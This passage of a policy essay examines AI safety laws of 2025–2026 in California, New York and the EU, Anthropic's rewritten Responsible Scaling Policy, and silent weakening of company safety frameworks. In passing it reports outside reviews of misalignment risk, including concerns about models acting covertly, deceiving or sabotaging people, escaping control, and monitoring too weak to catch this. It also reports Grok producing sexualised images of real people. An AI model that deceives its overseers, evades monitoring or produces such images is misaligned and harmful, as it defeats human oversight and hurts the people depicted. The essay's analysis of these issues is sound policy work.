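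The American government was also losing interest in the pledges. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. As Wang and colleagues note, nobody cancelled the White House commitments, so the companies were still bound by the promises they had made to the Biden administration.

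## The AI laws of 2025 and 2026: what they require and what caused them

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first major American attempt to make AI safety promises binding, and it came before most of the breaches. State senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023, two months after companies made the first White House commitments, and introduced the full bill in February 2024. At that point OpenAI's Superalignment team still existed and nobody had signed the Seoul commitments. Broken pledges therefore can't explain why the bill existed. The proposals in both California and New York became looser as the breaches accumulated, so broken pledges don't seem to have made the later laws stricter either.

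### The bill California's governor vetoed

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. The committee's analysis of the next bill, *SB 53* (2025), summarises what the vetoed bill would have required. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, required outside audits and created a state board to oversee developers. If a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the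 computing power used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

The bill combined several kinds of rule. The shutdown requirement was fairly prescriptive, and the safety protocol was management-based. The ban on unreasonable risk required a result and let the company choose the method, but the bill gave no measure of how much risk was unreasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not it was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence that could keep pace with the technology. But he agreed that California should not wait for a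 catastrophe, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences.

Newsom's point about small models probably wasn't the main reason for his veto. The law he signed a year later uses the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill and places most of its duties on an even narrower group of companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, said at the time that he didn't believe this reason, since Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had warned that the bill might drive businesses out of California, and that Nancy Pelosi had urged Newsom not to sign it.

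Wiener had presented the bill as a light-touch measure in line with what many companies had already promised. After the veto, he called the companies' commitments "admirable" but said voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). His argument rested on distrust of voluntary promises in general, and he did not accuse any company of breaking one.

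### What SB 53 requires

Newsom then asked a group of experts to study the question. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow many of their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident involving a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack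 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside testers. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company could in principle meet the requirement on outside testers by explaining that it rarely uses any. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

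SB 53 also requires a report on each new model, no later than its release, with summaries of the company's risk assessments. This seems to forbid what Google did in March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before any safety report. But there may be a loophole, because the law doesn't count a release as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and Google called its release experimental and said it wanted feedback.

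SB 53 prohibits companies from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. This protection would have covered some of the people whom OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged from speaking, but only if they reported to their managers, the state attorney general or a federal authority. The law does not protect employees for talking to journalists, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's broken promise of computing power.

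Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow. A company has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury, and by then the thieves may have had the weights for months. In July 2025 the bill still covered any unauthorised access to the weights, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

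The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Suppose finishing the tests in its framework would delay a company's model by a month and cost it $30 million in sales. Even if the company were certain to be caught, the fine for one violation would be far smaller than the lost sales. A company that finished the tests anyway would be acting on principle or out of fear of bad publicity.

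### How the bill became weaker

In July 2025 the committee added annual outside audits, starting in 2030, to check whether companies followed their own frameworks. By September, legislators had removed the audits "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee. They had also dropped stricter incident reports, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

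If broken pledges were making legislators stricter, we would expect the opposite. Between March and July 2025, Google published a report late, and xAI missed a deadline and released Grok 4 without a finished framework. Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The companies' lobbying mattered more than anger about their conduct.

Pledges did influence SB 53 in another way. In their formal findings, the legislators wrote that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers" were reporting consistently enough to protect the public, so reporting had to be mandatory. They responded to uneven pledges by making the industry's own practice compulsory.

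### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original version was stricter than SB 53 and would have barred a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. She had objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the claim about rigid law were right, we would expect the opposite complaint, that the bill was too detailed. Eight days before she signed, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws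 they considered too burdensome, so New York also had a practical reason to stay close to California.

The amendments replaced most of the act with California's text. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains no ban on deploying models with unreasonable risks, and it repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. It is tougher than California's law in some respects, since companies must describe their safety practices "in detail", report incidents within 72 hours and pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The fine for a second violation can reach $3 million. The office can also write regulations, including further reporting requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If American AI law becomes more detailed, this office may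 be one of the first to add that detail.

TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors, as saying that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law". But when the sponsors celebrated its signing in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they cited experts' warnings about biological attacks, hacking and loss of control over AI, and didn't mention any broken promise.

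### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Legislators agreed on these duties in December 2023, before any of the well-known breaches of voluntary safety pledges. They had added the duties to an older proposal mainly because ChatGPT had shown how widely people would use such models.

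A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show the EU's AI Office that it obeys the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories to the code must have a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), they must assess the framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. They must also send the office a report on each covered model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The code counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident even if nobody has been hurt.

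| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Normally over 10²⁵ operations |
| After a change to the framework | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Same | Write a changelog and notify the AI Office within 5 business days |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
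| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start of enforcement | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

The European fines are for breaking the Act, since the code carries no penalties. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, enough to outweigh the cost of many delays.

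### Company promises with legal force

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the companies' own documents became the basis for all three regimes. Under both state laws, a company can be fined for failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

This resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation but lacks some of its safeguards. Neither state has an agency that can reject a company's framework as too lax. The AI Office can demand improvements, but a company doesn't need its approval before releasing a model. SB 53 requires only a channel for anonymous employee reports, rather than independent inspectors inside each company.

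The rules for revisions are also weaker than in the offshore oil industry. When a British platform operator makes material changes, they have no legal effect until the regulator accepts them. An AI company in California can weaken its framework and explain why a month later, and the attorney general can then hold it only to the weaker version.

Making a promise enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less, as happened with American websites' privacy policies around 2000. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. One harmless reason for a separate document is that each law has its own list of required topics, but the separation also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the law may not enforce.

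Even so, these laws improve on what existed before. A developer as large as xAI now faces legal risk if it goes months without a safety framework, and a company can be sued for lying about its safety practices. The laws are also about as flexible as binding laws can be, so if they fail, it will probably be because they require too little.

### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act also sets much more detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores people for credit or helps the police. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and have the system assessed before sale. Some requirements are very specific. Companies must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the police use a system to identify someone by their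 face, at least two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

Broken AI pledges did not cause this part of the Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than two years before the White House commitments, and modelled it on the EU's older product safety laws.

Since then, legislators have been loosening it. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and European governments worried about falling behind the United States and China. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The following May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into products like lifts and toys. The most prescriptive major AI law therefore offers no evidence yet on whether detailed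 rules make people safer.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X users discovered that they could post a photo of a woman and ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to show her in a bikini or less clothing. Grok posted the images publicly, often within seconds. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

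Governments responded faster than they had to any broken safety pledge. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed. The British regulator Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok and opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. X first limited the image tool to paying customers, then said it would stop Grok from undressing real people in images.

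This case is a useful test because xAI had missed its deadline for a safety framework months earlier, and no government is known to have objected publicly. xAI had made hardly any pledge that covered the images. Its safety framework dealt with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and the company had not joined the developers who promised the White House in September 2024 to guard against sexual images made without consent. X's own rules did ban such images, but the investigators relied on laws against them and on platforms' legal duties. The victims were easy to identify, and anyone with an account could see the harm. Research on how disasters become laws would predict that governments would react more strongly to such harm than to a missed deadline.

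The scandal also sped up legislation that was already under way. Britain had made it a crime in 2025 to create such images, and it brought the offence into force in February 2026. Its government had also announced in December 2025 that it would ban apps designed to undress people. In the EU, the May 2026 agreement that delayed the high-risk rules also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

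The European ban is a strict rule that followed a scandal, as in the claim, but there is little reason to expect it to make anyone less safe, because it prohibits something with almost no legitimate use. The three countries that blocked Grok also relented quickly, restoring access by early February after X promised new safeguards.

### How much detail a law needs

Legislators who agree that frontier models need regulation still have trouble deciding which models to cover. Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and outsiders can often estimate it. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today falls under SB 53, but in two years a rival could train an equally capable one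 with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover it. Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem, because ordinary models eventually cross a threshold that legislators meant for the most advanced ones.

The revenue test has a gap too. A startup that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing could train one of the world's most powerful models without having to publish a framework.

A threshold does less harm if someone can update it quickly. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure, and it can also designate a model below that figure based on factors such as test results and the number of users. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to dangerous models that the figure misses. Early versions of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed this power to satisfy opponents in industry, which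 made the law more rigid. Now a state department can only recommend changes each year, and the legislature has to pass them.

Vague standards have the opposite weakness, because a company can't be sure what they require and a regulator has trouble proving a violation. For example, California's SB 53 has a rule on revisions but does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). If a company changed "we will test for this danger" to "we aim to test for this danger", it could call the change stylistic, while critics would say it had abandoned the promise. A court might take years to decide, and the technology changes every few months.

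Schuett and colleagues propose starting with general principles under close oversight and adding specific rules later to resolve this dilemma. One reason to start with principles is that AI's dangers are uncertain, and principles let a government act early without committing to one technical solution. In its July 2025 analysis, the California committee quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, that early measures based on limited evidence might prove useless, while waiting could leave society unprepared.

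California has taken only the first of these steps. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but no agency has the job of judging whether a framework is any good. New York's new office and the AI Office are closer to what Schuett and colleagues proposed. Without such an agency, California would probably struggle to learn which specific rules to add.

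But legislators can write some specific rules without first settling any scientific questions. For example, they can require a company to report stolen model weights within three days, or to mark every change in a new version of its framework. Such rules specify a small action that is easy to check and leave companies free to choose their safety methods.

### Enforcement so far

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, which had drawn attention to xAI's missed deadline, said OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The group interpreted OpenAI's framework as requiring, for such a model, safeguards against the model itself deceiving or sabotaging people, and said OpenAI had not put them in place.

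OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it had not seen this model do. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The dispute shows how this type of law can work and how it can fail. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety results, as the law now requires. But OpenAI had written the rule and could explain afterwards what it meant. If an agency had to approve the rule first, as Braithwaite proposed, it could have asked about the ambiguous sentence before anyone relied on it.

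On 2 August 2026, Europe's AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. It can also demand documents from them and test their models. It doesn't have to announce such requests, so outsiders may not know how often it makes them.

There is very little evidence on whether these laws have changed what companies do. Zhu found that companies were no more open about their revisions after SB 53 took effect, but he had too few cases to draw conclusions about the law's effect, and he didn't measure safety. California's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027, and New York's isn't due until 2028. Both summaries will combine the reports and omit company names, so readers won't be able to tell which developers had the most incidents.

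## Pause commitments withdrawn and frameworks rewritten, 2026

The laws in California, New York and the European Union depend on safety frameworks that companies write and can change. On 24 February 2026, less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote the oldest of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause if the required safeguards were not ready.

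Anthropic gave two reasons. It argued that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead, and that strict thresholds had given it a reason not to admit that its models had crossed them. The second reason bears directly on the claim that rigid rules make safety worse.

### The promise before 2026

The original RSP sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As a model gained more dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, it would need the protections of a higher level. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its protections, the company would "pause the scaling" or delay the models' release.

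This promise always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024 so that it could also lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make the case to the US government for regulation.

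The same revision softened the promise. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive could approve simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic did not include this in its list of changes, and said there that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu treats this as a leading example of a silent change. A firmer promise, to pause training if ASL-3 security was not in place, remained until 2026.

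### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures the company will take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, which include security controls and classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests). But it moved the most demanding measures, such as security good enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model's weights, into its recommendations for the industry. The company says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

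Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its models, including some that only its employees can use, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too.

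Anthropic still promises to delay models that could dramatically accelerate research, but only under conditions that depend on its rivals. If it clearly has the lead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

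Anthropic also stopped listing the exact protections that future models would need, because it had come to see such lists as "overly rigid". It now says a developer should make a strong argument that its model is safe enough. This resembles Britain's offshore safety cases, but a regulator has to accept those. Anthropic's own chief executive and the employee in charge of the RSP approve its Risk Reports. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' arguments are adequate.

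### Would pausing alone make the world safer?

Anthropic first argues that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company stops to build safeguards and the rest carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Even if rivals are careless, a pause by Anthropic makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the risk from them by more than it lowers Anthropic's own. Suppose Anthropic's models have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a rival's have a 3 per cent chance, for a total of about 4 per cent. A pause removes Anthropic's 1 per cent, so the rival's figure would have to rise above 4 per cent for the world to become more dangerous. That could happen if the rival had been copying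 Anthropic's safety methods, or if it used revenue from the customers it gained to speed up development. Anthropic gave no estimate of either effect in version 3.0. It also has an obvious interest in believing that the world is safer with Anthropic leading, and any other developer could make the same claim about itself.

The old escape clause already covered a race with careless rivals. According to Williams and Freund, the main practical difference is that Anthropic now starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Before, it started from strong protections and needed a reason to lower them.

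A collective action problem is also a good argument for binding law, since a law can make every company stop at once. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation, given its own reasoning. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had said that sufficient regulation did not look likely. In 2026 Amodei called for the government to have the power to block releases, which partly answers Williams and Freund's criticism.

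### Do strict thresholds discourage honesty?

Under the old RSP, Anthropic could be forced to adopt very expensive protections or pause if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also ran the tests and interpreted the results, which were often ambiguous. It argued that this gave it an incentive to decide that a model fell just short of the threshold, which could mislead the public about the risk.

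The record gives this argument some support. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. The strict rule had led the company to adopt demanding protections without waiting for proof. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It announced the change and said that theft by insiders added little to the dangers the standard addressed. Still, a company that finds a requirement hard to meet can change the requirement as well as the test result.

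Aviation had a similar problem under binding law. Boeing classified an MCAS malfunction as less serious than it was, and so avoided the strictest safety requirements. In both cases, the company that stood to lose from a bad result had a large part in judging it. An outside judge would remove much of the incentive to be lenient, and so would a trigger that is easy to check, such as SB 53's threshold for computing power. Anthropic's argument is therefore good against strict rules that companies apply to themselves, but much weaker against strict rules in general.

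Milder consequences can make companies more honest and still leave people less safe. Suppose a company has ten equally dangerous models that cross a threshold. If crossing it requires a pause, the company might admit this for three models, and pausing might prevent 90 per cent of the harm from those three. If crossing it requires only a report and some extra monitoring, the company might admit it for nine models but prevent just 20 per cent of their harm. The strict rule would then prevent 27 per cent of the total harm and the mild rule 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, and with different ones the mild rule could prevent more harm.

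### A threshold that kept moving

The new RSP has not ended arguments about whether Anthropic's models have crossed a threshold. The hardest threshold to define concerns AI that automates AI research. Before February 2026, a model crossed the first such threshold if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company would then have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 changed the test to whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic revised that definition in April and again on 8 July.

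Under the July definition, Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly helps to double the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, "effective" computing power, which combines more chips with better methods, is multiplied by 9 in a normal year. At double the rate, it is multiplied by 81, because two years' growth happens in one.

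To cross the threshold, the rate of progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much. Suppose easy improvements run out, so that progress without AI would fall from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, and AI brings it back up to 9. AI has then doubled the rate, since a factor of 9 is two successive factors of 3. But Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because progress is no faster than before. It explained that it wants to detect a runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend might just continue. That is a reasonable aim, but AI could be doing much of a company's research at this point while the company remained below the threshold.

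METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later examined Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after this change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The evidence was hard to interpret, so that disagreement doesn't show that Anthropic avoided an inconvenient answer. But under the new policy, if Anthropic decides that its models have crossed the main threshold for automated research, it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report and delay development in the two situations described above. The incentive Anthropic complained about therefore remains, though it is weaker than before.

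### Was the change an improvement?

Williams and Freund, who wrote their assessment for the research organisation GovAI, were negative at first but became more positive after studying the details. Their main concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Keeping the old promise would have sent a credible warning, since companies rarely give up revenue to make a point, and breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulation. They don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic says in a Risk Report that the danger is too high and releases the model anyway.

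They also reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's promises. The pause had always been conditional because of the escape clause, but Anthropic had given the impression that it was binding and had not corrected people who thought so. This supports the second step of the claim, at least among people who follow AI policy closely. It is weak evidence about the wider public, most of whom have probably never heard of the RSP.

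However, Anthropic did not lower any existing protections, and no other leading developer gave as structured an explanation for going ahead with its models. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honor. In their view, whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

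This verdict is sensible if the old promise was empty. But a promise can influence a company even when outsiders doubt it, because breaking it in public is embarrassing and may make a law more likely. Anthropic avoided most of those consequences by withdrawing the promise before any model tested it, though the people who organised a November 2026 statement calling the company unsafe cited the withdrawal.

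The dispute continued that autumn in an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin objected to the loss of the pause commitment and to the absence of anything binding about internally used models in Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model. If Anthropic delayed Mythos for safety, the delay shows that a company can hold back a model without having promised to. However, Mowshowitz thought that other considerations had forced several of the decisions on the list.

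### What outside reviewers made of the Risk Reports

Risk Reports are the main replacement for the pause commitment, so their accuracy matters. In the first one, from February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published both the original review and a version updated to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

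The second report came out in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. For example, it defends eight claims to argue that there is a low risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One of these claims is that Anthropic's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly.

According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the 186-page report. It also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. This was more serious than missing a roadmap goal, because the classifiers are part of the ASL-3 protections, the most important promise to survive the rewrite. A company could easily have kept quiet about such a failure.

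In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

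The reassuring part of this verdict may not last. The models' limited abilities protect people only until the models improve, which is also when a pause commitment would have mattered most.

The October review was fairly light, since the researchers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the researchers did not change their conclusions. For another review, published in November, Anthropic gave METR much more access to private data but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check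 most of the evidence behind them.

Fewer Anthropic employees can now check whether the public Risk Reports hide too much. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised to share unredacted reports with all regular-clearance staff and noted that they could object if the public version left out too much. In July it narrowed that promise to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. It said some information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

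Outsiders have probably learned more from two Risk Reports and their reviews than from the pause commitment. But when METR finds a report's reasoning inadequate, Anthropic does not have to delay anything.

### Weaker promises at other companies

Other companies also loosened their promises. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, reported in its July 2026 AI Safety Index that four companies had weakened their pause pledges. Zhu records similar changes. Meta used to say it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, but now says it may do so if there is strong additional evidence that safeguards bring the risk down to a moderate level. In 2025, a few months after OpenAI adopted its clause about rivals, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk its models add to that from competitors' models. Because some companies were loosening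 their promises before Anthropic dropped its own, Anthropic can't have caused the whole trend.

The frameworks were not very demanding to begin with. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached only 52 per cent. These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may be more careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues also warned that without a list of changes, outsiders can't tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it.

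### How many changes are silent

To measure this problem, Zhu collected every public version he could find from the twelve developers that had published frameworks, along with whatever each company said about its revisions. He then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and found 710 cases in which a company had kept, changed, removed or added a commitment.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn about it. A change counted as announced if the account made clear what had changed and in which direction. It counted as partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or a group of commitments it belonged to, but did not make clear how it had changed. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient version:

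- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes
- lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes in its February 2026 revision. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. Counting the partly announced changes as unannounced gives the strict rate of 58/86, or 67 per cent. Counting only the 27 that were not announced at all gives the lenient rate of 27/86, or 31 per cent. The table covers all eight revisions for which a company published an account and Zhu could calculate these rates.

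| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 2026 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
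| Microsoft, 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2026 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs are from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. In one, xAI dropped a rule that any model it released must be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, and replaced it with general language about acceptable risk.

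Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping the pause commitment, but it made other changes in February without announcing them. It stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it moved its commitments on security audits into its separate compliance framework without telling readers of the RSP. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, with most of its recent revisions, but not with this one, which was the largest.

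### Are companies hiding bad news?

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers the share to 48 per cent. Both percentages give a minor reporting rule the same weight as a promise to pause, so neither measures how much safety improved or declined.

On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. The difference appeared in seven of the eight revisions. This may be because companies prefer to talk about their improvements, though Zhu does not claim to know their motives. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies were about as likely to leave out a weakening completely as a strengthening, but they were more likely to describe a weakening vaguely.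 For example, when DeepMind removed the figure of a twofold acceleration from one of its thresholds, it said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Anthropic's February revision showed hardly any difference on the strict reading, with 77 per cent of weakenings and 75 per cent of strengthenings silent.

The strict rate was 60 per cent in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67 per cent in the five after it, though the two groups include different companies.

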